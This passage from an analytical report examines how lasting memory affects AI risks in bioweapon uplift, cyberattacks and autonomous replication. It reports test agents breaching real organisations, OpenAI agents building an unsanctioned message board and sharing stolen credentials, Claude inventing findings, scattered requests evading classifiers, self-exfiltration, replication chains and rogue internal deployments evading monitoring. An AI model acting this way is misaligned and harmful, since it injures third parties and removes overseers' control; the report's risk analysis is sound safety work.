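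The AI group did better on measures of partial progress. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and completed one of the core tasks about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range is 0.74 to 2.62, where values below 1 mean AI made success less likely.

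The trial resembles the situation Anthropic describes, in which a person works for weeks and regularly returns with questions (about 23 a day in the trial). Participants carried what they had learned from session to session. The researchers deliberately varied only access to AI, so the results can't show how much a model's memory of earlier chats might add. But five people completed the core tasks without AI, so those tasks can't depend on an AI system's memory.

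The difficulties that Hong and colleagues describe also have little to do with forgetting. Models often gave wrong technical details, and beginners may not have recognised a bad answer or known what to ask next. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

AI had a much larger effect on tasks that people could do entirely at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with AI and without it over two months. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with AI or without it. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% confidence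 interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Participants in this trial started a new document for their notes with each task, so again the human kept the record. The tasks were also largely separate, so a model needed little information from earlier ones. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them. On the multiple-choice sets, those models answered from a single prompt, with no worked examples or earlier attempts to learn from. The knowledge they used was already in their weights, and the novices had trouble getting the models to provide it.

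The two trials measured different things, and a good written answer does not guarantee a working result in a laboratory. Both trials used models from 2025, which are well behind those now on sale. The trials are better evidence about where novices get stuck than about how much uplift late-2026 models provide.

### Developers' tests and Anthropic's ratings

In Anthropic's own trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to the February report, people with only the internet scored 25%, those using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those using the stronger Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times the internet-only score. Every participant still ran into critical failures. Anthropic had set the threshold for requiring stronger protections at 2.8 times the internet-only score, or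 70%. Opus 4's score was below that threshold, but its 13-point margin of error extended above it, and Anthropic applied the stronger protections.

In a two-day exercise, participants can use the draft to resume on the second day where they stopped on the first. The trial therefore supports the view that a person with a document and a model can make substantial progress even if the model has no lasting memory. It provides little evidence about a project of several months. Anthropic did not repeat the trial with the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, because it now reserves these expensive studies for models that might qualify for lighter protections. As a result, the effect of the strongest models in the February report on human planners has not been measured.

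Automated tests fill part of this gap. On a set of virology questions with images, Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, against 22.1% for human experts. Each question stands alone, so the model doesn't need to remember earlier ones. Anthropic also uses longer tasks that cover more of the process, and reports results based on five attempts at each. Its models scored 0.89 and 0.91 on two of these, above a threshold of 0.8. This scoring rewards repeated attempts, even if the model learns nothing from one to the next. The results show what models know and can work out, but Anthropic finds it hard to say how much that would help someone running a complex project for months.

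The company's overall ratings reflect both its models' abilities and its safeguards. The August ratings come from thezvi's account and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Novel weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

In August Anthropic also changed its February rating for known weapons to "low", after finding that one set of filters had been off for eleven months.

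The rating for novel weapons stayed the same even though Anthropic's assessment of its models changed. In February, it judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced groups working on such weapons. By August, it accepted that its models may provide significant uplift to such groups, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic had revised the threshold on 26 May, from AI that could "significantly help" these groups to AI that can substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic (2026) says the new wording more closely matches the threat it is concerned about. thezvi considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that route, since a model that makes a capable team much faster could be dangerous without replacing anyone.

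### Where lasting memory could matter

In this pathway, the human carries information about the project between sessions, but can only pass on what they notice and understand. A beginner's summary may leave out the detail that explains a failure. An assistant with a full record of the project could compare this week's result with something the user mentioned a month ago, and raise a problem the user would not have asked about. Since novices in both trials struggled to use the models well, an assistant that depends less on their questions could plausibly give more uplift.

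Written memory would be enough for this, and ordinary chat products already offer it. The size of the benefit is conjecture, because neither trial compared the same models with and without memory. Two findings suggest it would be modest. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at the one task where the researchers could check. Written memory can also preserve mistakes, as when agents in *Continual Learning Bench* held on to early false beliefs. Repeating the laboratory trial, but clearing the models' memory after each session for half of the AI group, could settle much of the uncertainty.

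Memory is more likely to be necessary for novel work, because a team designing something new can't look up the answer and has to learn from its own results, including the failures. If a leading specialist's value lies in judgement built up over years of such results, a model with fixed weights may be unable to replace that person, however good its notes are. This applies Byrnes's argument about open-ended science to weapons development, and it would mean that novel work requires memory stored in the model's weights.

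However, the team described in Anthropic's threshold includes trained scientists, who can keep records and learn from experiments. The model only has to supply what they lack. If that is mainly rare knowledge, the model may have learned much of it in ordinary training, and the team could put its results in the context window. Physical work may also limit progress more than expertise does. According to thezvi, the August report includes estimates that language models have so far had little effect on the development cycle in biotechnology, partly because of physical bottlenecks. No published trial tests whether a model can substitute for a leading specialist over a long novel project, so the claim that this would require learning in the weights is also conjecture.

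Anthropic's probability estimates give a sense of how much such learning could matter. According to thezvi, the August report puts the chance that a given group attempts a novel weapon at 1 to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10%, and the chance that a finished weapon is used at 5 to 20% per decade. Multiplying these ranges gives 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for each group. The report's overall range, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, is ten times higher at both ends, which would fit about ten such groups. thezvi thinks several of these figures are too low, especially for accidental release.

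Lasting memory would mainly affect the chance that an attempt succeeds. If it doubled that chance and changed nothing else, the total risk would double. More groups might also make an attempt if success looked achievable. Nobody has measured either effect, but the starting estimates differ by a factor of 400, so even a doubling would be small compared with the existing uncertainty.

### Failed filters and scattered requests

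Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO (2026) reports that unnamed actors tried to use Anthropic's models for research that could have led to biological weapons. With one exception, the cases across all seven kinds of activity involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos classes.

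Besides removing hazardous material from training data, which a later section discusses, developers rely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier detects a restricted biology request to Fable 5, it sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Classifiers protect only the traffic that passes through them, and one large stream of traffic went unchecked by classifiers for eleven months.

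From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's account of the August report. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic now thinks that someone seeking a weapon could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

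After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the tests, and found a few conversations with possible dual uses but no clear misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, but thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other undetected failures of this kind exist.

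This failure had nothing to do with memory in the models. A contractor with a fresh session and a fixed model had access that the filters should have restricted. But part of Anthropic's reassurance does depend on continuity. Anthropic points out that most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is, the reasoning is that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. But one person can connect many short conversations, just as the participants in the laboratory trial connected 39 sessions. Conversation length is therefore weak evidence unless someone also checks what each person asked over time. The review of the messages themselves is better evidence, because it covered short conversations as well as long ones.

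Defenders face the same problem in ordinary use, where a person with a long project may send requests that look innocent one at a time, and a filter that sees only the current session cannot connect them. In February, Anthropic thought this route was unlikely to give significant uplift, because it had designed its classifiers to limit what someone could gain from seemingly harmless questions. It had also put less emphasis on reviewing conversations afterwards because it had found the results hard to act on. Its position has since changed, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. It requires the company's most capable models to have safeguards that work across a stored window of usage.

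ai.rud.is puts the planned window at 30 days and reports that Anthropic has already caught several attacks only by looking across many requests. Those cases involved stolen accounts or access keys, so they show that the approach can work without showing how well it would detect a weapons project. Anthropic expects such a project to last for months, and a defender would need to keep its own record of earlier warnings to follow one from beginning to end. Storing the data also has a cost in privacy. Some business customers had arranged for Anthropic to retain nothing, and the company now plans to let them hold the records themselves.

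## Cyberattacks

An agent can carry out a whole cyberattack itself, because the work consists of reading text, running programs and sending messages. It therefore has to keep track of its own progress, whereas in the weapons pathway the person who does the physical work also remembers the project. How much the agent must remember from earlier sessions depends on the kind of attack. A single agent may break into one network in one long run. People may use many agents as tools in a campaign against many organisations. An attacker may also learn from each break-in, which makes the next one easier.

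| Kind of attack | State it needs | Where that state can be |
|---|---|---|
| One long intrusion by one agent | The layout of the network, working passwords, failed attempts | The context window and its summaries, files made during the run, the network itself |
| A campaign run by people with agents | Progress against each target, stolen data, decisions about what comes next | The operators, their logs, the scaffold, the access already gained |
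| An attacker that improves with every target | Lessons and tools that work on unfamiliar networks | Notes, saved programs, possibly changed weights |

Access to a compromised network, like the stolen password described earlier, is state in the outside world. An operator's log of that access counts as written memory if a later session can read it.

### A whole intrusion in one run

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company with a planted 32-step attack route, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the route, in April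 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) gives results for a much harder range. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

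| Model | Successful runs on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both Astra models cost an average of $10 to $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they effectively started where an attacker already inside the network would. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the models can move through a network than of how well they can break into one from outside.

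Runs this long can outgrow any context window. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that AISI's scaffold used compaction on The Last Ones, where each run could use up to 100 million tokens. In the paper's main experiments, on software, mathematics and medicine, compaction began when the text passed 130,000 tokens, and the model wrote the summaries. The 100 million tokens include text that the scaffold sends again with every call, so the agent reads far fewer than 100 million tokens of new material. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. The Zero Energy runs typically lasted 15 to 43 hours, so they very probably relied on compaction or something similar.

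Compaction takes place within a session. An intrusion of this kind still succeeds if the agent can carry nothing into a later session, so it needs no cross-session memory. A poor summary may also do less damage here than in other long jobs, because the agent can examine the network again.

Both Astra models went beyond applying known methods by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before. Byrnes argues that open-ended discovery may need weights that keep changing. A model with fixed weights can evidently do a modest amount of discovery in one session, although 15 hours of security research is far less than years of science.

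The amount of work that fits into one session is also growing quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, did not solve Zero Energy, though it might have with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The Astra models solved it without any of these changes.

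*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, up from Sol's 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Better memory might help with those, but they may instead need a more capable model.

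### Single agents on real systems

In 2026, several models did the same to real organisations, not just simulated ones, by accident during tests. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each one, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards.

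In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It then used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts and stopped after identifying them as real. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

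Anthropic says that every incident involved a single instance working alone and that Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. These were therefore single-session intrusions, like those on AISI's ranges, but with real victims. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

Four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. The runs shared no memory, but they used the same model and the same exercise, which was enough to lead them all to the same target. To the company, this could have looked like one intruder who kept coming back. Repeated attacks are therefore weak evidence that an attacker remembers earlier ones.

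The incidents don't show that Claude would attack systems in ordinary use, and Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because the models had been told to carry out an attack in the exercises. Anthropic also found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took harmful actions about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time.

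According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's testing. The testers had deliberately given it internet access. AISI describes the activity as sustained and directed at real people and organisations. AISI has also found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempts unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

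### Campaigns run by people

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, and the operator worked for 5 to 20 minutes.

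The group's own software tracked the progress of each attack and combined results from many sessions. Claude also wrote text files recording what it had found, which passwords it had collected and how far each attack had advanced. With these records, the group could resume an attack after an interruption, continue it over several days and pass it from one operator to another. Anthropic adds that the operators did not have to reconstruct the progress by hand.

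They could presumably have done so, because they and the compromised networks would still have held much of the information. The agents' own memory was therefore not strictly necessary by the removal test. Without it, however, people would have had to brief the agents repeatedly on many targets, and the campaign would have lost much of its advantage in speed and labour. Memory stored as text was enough, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that learning in the weights played any part.

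The records were not always reliable. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is probably a smaller obstacle than in a biology project, where a mistaken note might waste weeks of laboratory work, because an agent can test a password immediately.

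Forgetting did not make Claude safer here. Many instances received only a small task that looked legitimate on its own, and an instance that could see the whole campaign would have had more reason to refuse. The group also lied to Claude about the purpose of the work. Anthropic eventually noticed the operation because the activity was so sustained, which it could see only by looking across many requests.

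Anthropic expected the techniques to spread, and warned that groups with less experience and fewer resources might now be able to carry out large attacks of this kind. The espionage group had relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, and its own software mainly connected those tools to Claude. Constantin reports that in December 2026, after the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

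Developers can't block such campaigns by leaving memory features out of their products. The espionage group kept records in its own software, and anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download, can also choose the software around it. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. But AISI cautions that this finding does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

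### The notes that agents left for one another

Anthropic's incidents involved isolated agents, but in July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after many agents had begun to share what they found. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and some to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were trying to complete their assigned cybersecurity exercises and inferred that Hugging Face might have material that would help. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

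The sharing began in May, during training. An agent that could not get a file it needed left a note on an internal server, asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. Agents in separate runs discovered such notes and added their own. The notes grew into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had designed, where agents exchanged requests, passwords, commands and results. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

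OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, and resumed its cyber tests two days later. On 8 July agents created a new message board in a different form. They developed rules for sorting messages, sharing tools and settling conflicts between agents. On 10 July one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed on the internet and posted them on the board, where agents in later evaluations could use them. By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

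Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the same events from the defender's side. The company's staff, who did not yet know where the attack came from, saw many short-lived computing environments and a log of more than 17,000 events. The intrusion could outlast any one environment because some of its state was stored on the message board and some consisted of access that agents had already gained.

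The board was shared memory in the full sense, but it is less clear whether the intrusion required it. On 9 July two agents independently gained control of the machines that housed their own test environments, so at least that step did not require agents to share results. Anthropic's incidents also show that one agent can break into a real system alone. But the Hugging Face agents reused passwords from the board, and agents in separate evaluations reproduced a method that another agent had found. A smaller intrusion might well have happened without the board, but the actual one probably spread further and faster because each run could start from what the others had found.

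A board like this can also pass on bad aims or planted instructions, which a later section discusses.

### Improving from one target to the next

The Hugging Face agents improved their position over several days, mostly by collecting facts about particular systems. An attacker that improves with every target needs lessons that apply to networks it has never seen. By definition, this requires some kind of cross-session memory, but it is uncertain whether text and saved programs can hold those lessons.

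Hacking is well suited to learning from experience because an intruder usually finds out quickly whether it got in. In many other fields, an agent can't tell a good lesson from a lucky accident. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025) argues that would-be attackers can improve their agents step by step because they have financial incentives and strong verifiers, which are reliable checks on whether an attempt worked. The paper concludes that safety assessments should allow for these improvements instead of testing only the original agent.

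Some of what an attacker learns stops being useful once defenders respond. After OpenAI removed the agents' shared password and blocked the flaws they had used, any notes about those flaws became mostly useless, and the agents needed another, previously unknown flaw to get out again. Hugging Face likewise revoked the stolen passwords and rebuilt the affected machines. General lessons, such as which kinds of system tend to be badly configured, stay useful for longer, and so do tools. An agent in a new session can run a program that worked before without having learned how to write it. Written memory and saved programs can store both the knowledge and the tools.

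It is harder to say how much this would help. In Qin and colleagues' harmless experiments, memory mostly helped agents get results sooner rather than get better results. If attacks follow the same pattern, notes would make the next break-in quicker and cheaper but wouldn't let attackers reach new targets. Speed matters a lot to an attacker who has to finish before somebody notices. AISI's range results can't settle this because they cover only successes against one network, not an agent's progress through a series of different ones.

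McFadyen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by comparing one long attempt with many short, independent ones on the same total budget. Spreading the budget over many attempts helped least on tasks in which the agent works in a lasting environment, such as a codebase, where starting over discards the agent's work and findings. The comparison covered software and mathematics and concerned state within one task, so it supports the value of keeping state in general more than the value of lessons from old targets.

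The Hugging Face incident may also include a case of learning in the weights. The research model behind the second message board had been in training while the first board existed and agents had unintended internet access. Training may have rewarded agents for using those channels, in which case the model kept the habit in July even though the original board was gone. The model may instead have come up with the idea independently, as the agents in May did. Even if the habit came from training, the model acquired it through the developer's updates to its weights, not by learning as it worked. Attackers could also retrain an open-weight model between campaigns, but that would be closer to Cursor's periodic updates than to a model that learns as it works.

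Written memory therefore seems sufficient for the kinds of improvement documented so far. Learning in the weights would matter more if expert hackers rely on intuitions about where weaknesses lie that they can't put into words. That is plausible, but the success of the Astra models on Zero Energy suggests that ordinary training already supplies a fair amount of this intuition. It also suggests that attackers may improve more by switching to the latest model than by learning from experience, even if they keep excellent notes. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved the range, while by mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it every time.

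### Real defenders and longer operations

All this evidence may be a poor guide to how a serious attack on a well-defended organisation would go. Zero Energy had automated controls but nobody who could investigate an alarm and shut the intruder out, so the test can't show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or cause lasting damage. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, argues that assessments now need active defenders, although such tests cost much more and depend on how skilled the defenders are. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave an attacker less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

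Defenders reduced the damage in both real incidents but did not prevent it, which partly answers this objection. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI and removed the attackers, but only after the agents had spent a weekend moving through several internal systems. The espionage group succeeded against only a handful of its roughly 30 targets, and Anthropic took ten days to map the operation while it banned accounts. Many organisations are less well protected than these, and AISI concluded as early as April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

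The stronger part of the objection is that attacks can take a long time. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* notes that a full offensive operation can take an expert weeks or months. Some of that time is labour, which a fast model can shorten. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy, for example, took 5 hours and 18 minutes. But some of it is waiting. A spy may want to read a ministry's correspondence for a year, and a saboteur may want to hold access in reserve until a crisis. A faster model can't shorten that kind of operation, which is unlikely to fit within a single session.

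An operation of this kind needs a record of what access exists, what the attacker has already tried and what the defenders have changed. A person can keep that record, but an agent working alone would need written memory and would have to manage it better than current agents usually do. Active defenders make this harder, because the attacker's notes go out of date whenever they change a password or rebuild a machine. The STALE test showed that models are poor at noticing when a memory has expired. An intruder can often check a note by trying it, but each failed attempt may set off an alarm.

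Better written memory would thus add most to long, quiet operations with little human direction. Short, aggressive attacks would gain less from it. The range results and the accidental intrusions also provide more direct evidence for these short attacks than for long operations, and OpenAI's lower threshold for catastrophe, $1 billion of damage from a single incident, does not require an attacker to stay for months. Keeping essential services down for a long time would be harder, since defenders would restore them and the attacker would have to return. If no person directed that effort, the agent would also have to solve the separate problem of keeping itself running.

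## Autonomous replication and unauthorised deployments

An unauthorised deployment is a copy of a model running without its developer's approval or monitoring, inside or outside the company. In the full version of the threat, a model finds somewhere to run, gets computing power and the money to pay for it, makes more copies of itself, and survives people's attempts to shut them down. Any catastrophe would come from what a model did once nobody was watching it, which could include the attacks described in the previous section, and not from the copying itself. Anthropic adds that an escape could be dangerous even if the model fails to keep itself running, because its weights would be on a less secure server, where someone else could steal them.

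### Copying and adapting

In 2023, ARC Evals (now METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave this threat its usual name, "autonomous replication and adaptation". The term meant that an agent could acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. Replication and adaptation have very different memory requirements.

Copying is a short task. The agent moves some files to another computer, runs them and checks that they work. If it loses track halfway, it can look at the disks to see which files are already there.

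A copy that runs for weeks has to keep adapting. It must pay bills, replace accounts that hosting companies close, repair software after an update breaks it, and respond when defenders change their methods. To do this, it needs to know which accounts it holds, when each payment is due and what got earlier copies caught. An agent that starts each session with a blank context could not recover most of this by inspecting its own machine. By the removal test, then, adapting, unlike copying, needs cross-session memory unless a person helps or a single session lasts the whole time. Written memory should be enough for the record-keeping, since much of it consists of lists of accounts and payments and a log of past events.

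Rapid copying can partly make up for poor adaptation. In an example with invented numbers, 100 copies are running, defenders remove 40% of them each week, and each pair of survivors makes one new copy. The population is multiplied by 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 each week, so about 35 copies remain after ten weeks. If notes help the copies avoid some earlier mistakes, and defenders remove only 30% a week, the multiplier becomes 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 and there are about 163 copies after ten weeks. At this rate of copying, the population shrinks only if defenders remove more than a third of the copies each week, so a modest benefit from memory can be enough to turn decline into growth. Real defenders would also improve with practice, which would put copies that learn nothing at a further disadvantage.

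### Three things an agent could copy

The most familiar version of the threat is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to an outside server. *Personality Self-Replicators* (Egg Syntax, 2026) estimates that a model with 500 billion weights takes up about a terabyte, which would need more than nine days to upload over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second. Data centres have much faster connections, so developers deliberately limit how fast data can leave. Anthropic does this for its sensitive systems, which makes a transfer of several terabytes slower and easier to notice, and it also requires a second employee to approve access to the weights. Memory would do little to remove these obstacles of size and security. They also protect only closed models, because an agent running on an open-weight model has no need to steal its weights.

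Egg Syntax is concerned about the copying of much smaller files. An agent built on the open-source OpenClaw gets its character and standing aims from a few text files totalling about 50 kilobytes, roughly a twenty-millionth of the size of those weights. Even with its history and to-do list added, the files would upload in about a second. The copy then sends its requests to the same commercial model as the original, so no weights leave the developer's servers, and the rest of the software is free to download. Egg Syntax considered the technical steps well within the ability of models available in early 2026.

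In this case the written memory is what gets copied. Deleting the files destroys that particular agent but leaves the model intact. Files also let a copy inherit what earlier copies learned, whereas a copy of unchanged weights without notes starts with only what the original knew at release. Egg Syntax expects this to set off a form of evolution, in which agents alter their own files as they work and those whose changes help them spread leave more copies, without needing to understand why they succeeded.

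Agents that replicate by copying only their files are easy to copy, but they depend on other companies. A hosting service can close the server, the model's provider can refuse the agent's requests, and a payment company can cut off its money. Egg Syntax thinks that stopping such agents could be anything from simple to very difficult. They could switch to an open-weight model or use cryptocurrency, for example, and they may be hard to notice if they do nothing obviously illegal. The most likely harms are scams, spam and stolen computing power. Egg Syntax compares the agents to computer viruses, which are costly and persistent but don't threaten civilisation. The Emotet malware, for example, was spreading again within a year of being taken down by police forces from eight countries in 2021. On this view, replicating files are less dangerous than replicating weights but will probably arrive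 sooner.

An agent's character can also move from files into a model's weights. In *Persona self-replication experiment*, researchers retrained GPT-4o to support a persona found in online communities, then had the persona direct its own transfer to an ordinary copy of GPT-4o and to Llama 3.3. The persona persisted in the new models without its original instructions. Such a transfer requires permission to retrain a model, so it is much harder than copying a text file, but a provider could not undo it by deleting a file.

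The last possibility is an unmonitored job inside the developer's own systems. A model that works for an AI company might start another instance on the company's chips, or give a program privileged access to a model already running, while avoiding the usual monitoring. Limits on outgoing data wouldn't help, because nothing leaves the company's systems. Anthropic treats such a deployment as a distinct risk only if it lasts at least a few days, and considers it serious only if the model can work effectively throughout. Starting the job could fit within one session, and it would keep running whether or not the agent that launched it remembered doing so. But using it to pursue a project for weeks would require a record of progress.

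| Thing copied or started | What it depends on | Memory needed to start | Memory needed to last for weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | A powerful server and money | None across sessions | Written memory |
| Personality files and notes | Someone else's model, a cheap server and a little money | Written memory, since the files are the agent | Written memory |
| An unmonitored internal job | The developer's chips or model access | None across sessions | Written memory |

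The right-hand column is less certain because nobody has published a case of an agent that kept itself running for weeks against opposition. Its entries are based on the assumption that such an agent lacks information. If the agent lacks skill at dealing with opponents, notes may not be enough.

### From RepliBench to chains of copies

RepliBench, a set of tests from AISI, was for some time the main measure of replication. It tests separate steps of the process, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto that computing power and to keep their access to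 it, which is the step most like adaptation. AISI warned that the tasks were simplified, and that in reality a model would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing.

Newer tests combine the steps. In Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), an agent has to break into another computer and set up a working copy of itself there. Earlier experiments gave the agent access to the target computer.

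| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |

Both Qwen models are open-weight, and the better one is small enough to run on a single data-centre chip. Palisade also demonstrated a chain of three hops, in which each copy broke into a new machine and produced another working copy. At a success rate of 33%, all three hops would succeed on the first attempt only about one time in 28. But an agent that fails can usually try again, and a growing population would have many copies trying at once, so a low success rate per attempt is only limited reassurance.

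*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) examines the narrower question of whether a model can write the program that lets it replicate. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the program's copy could itself produce a working copy. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion weights. None of the eighteen models run in compressed form on local machines succeeded. The only refusal came from a provider's content filter, which blocked the request to Claude Opus 5.5.

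Anthropic published its own study in October. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models replicated from start to finish in simplified tests with some security steps removed, and that models with fewer than 30 billion weights had trouble completing the process. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that small models may be only months from replicating on small devices, and that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down". Many of the points of control that Egg Syntax lists would then disappear, because a model that runs on an ordinary device needs no cloud account and no provider willing to answer its requests.

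These results are strong evidence that current models can copy themselves, at least where security is weak, but they address only the first half of METR's phrase. A three-hop chain shows that copies can make further copies, and each copy may need only the weights and the same instructions. It doesn't show that any copy could cover its own costs for a month or recover after a hosting company closed its account. Egg Syntax has proposed testing whether an agent can keep itself running for a week, which would come closer to testing the second half.

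### What agents have done inside AI companies

Replication tests measure what a model can do when researchers ask it to. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether a model would start an unauthorised deployment unasked, and get away with it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR assessed whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start what it calls a rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents in use between 16 February and 16 March plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust.

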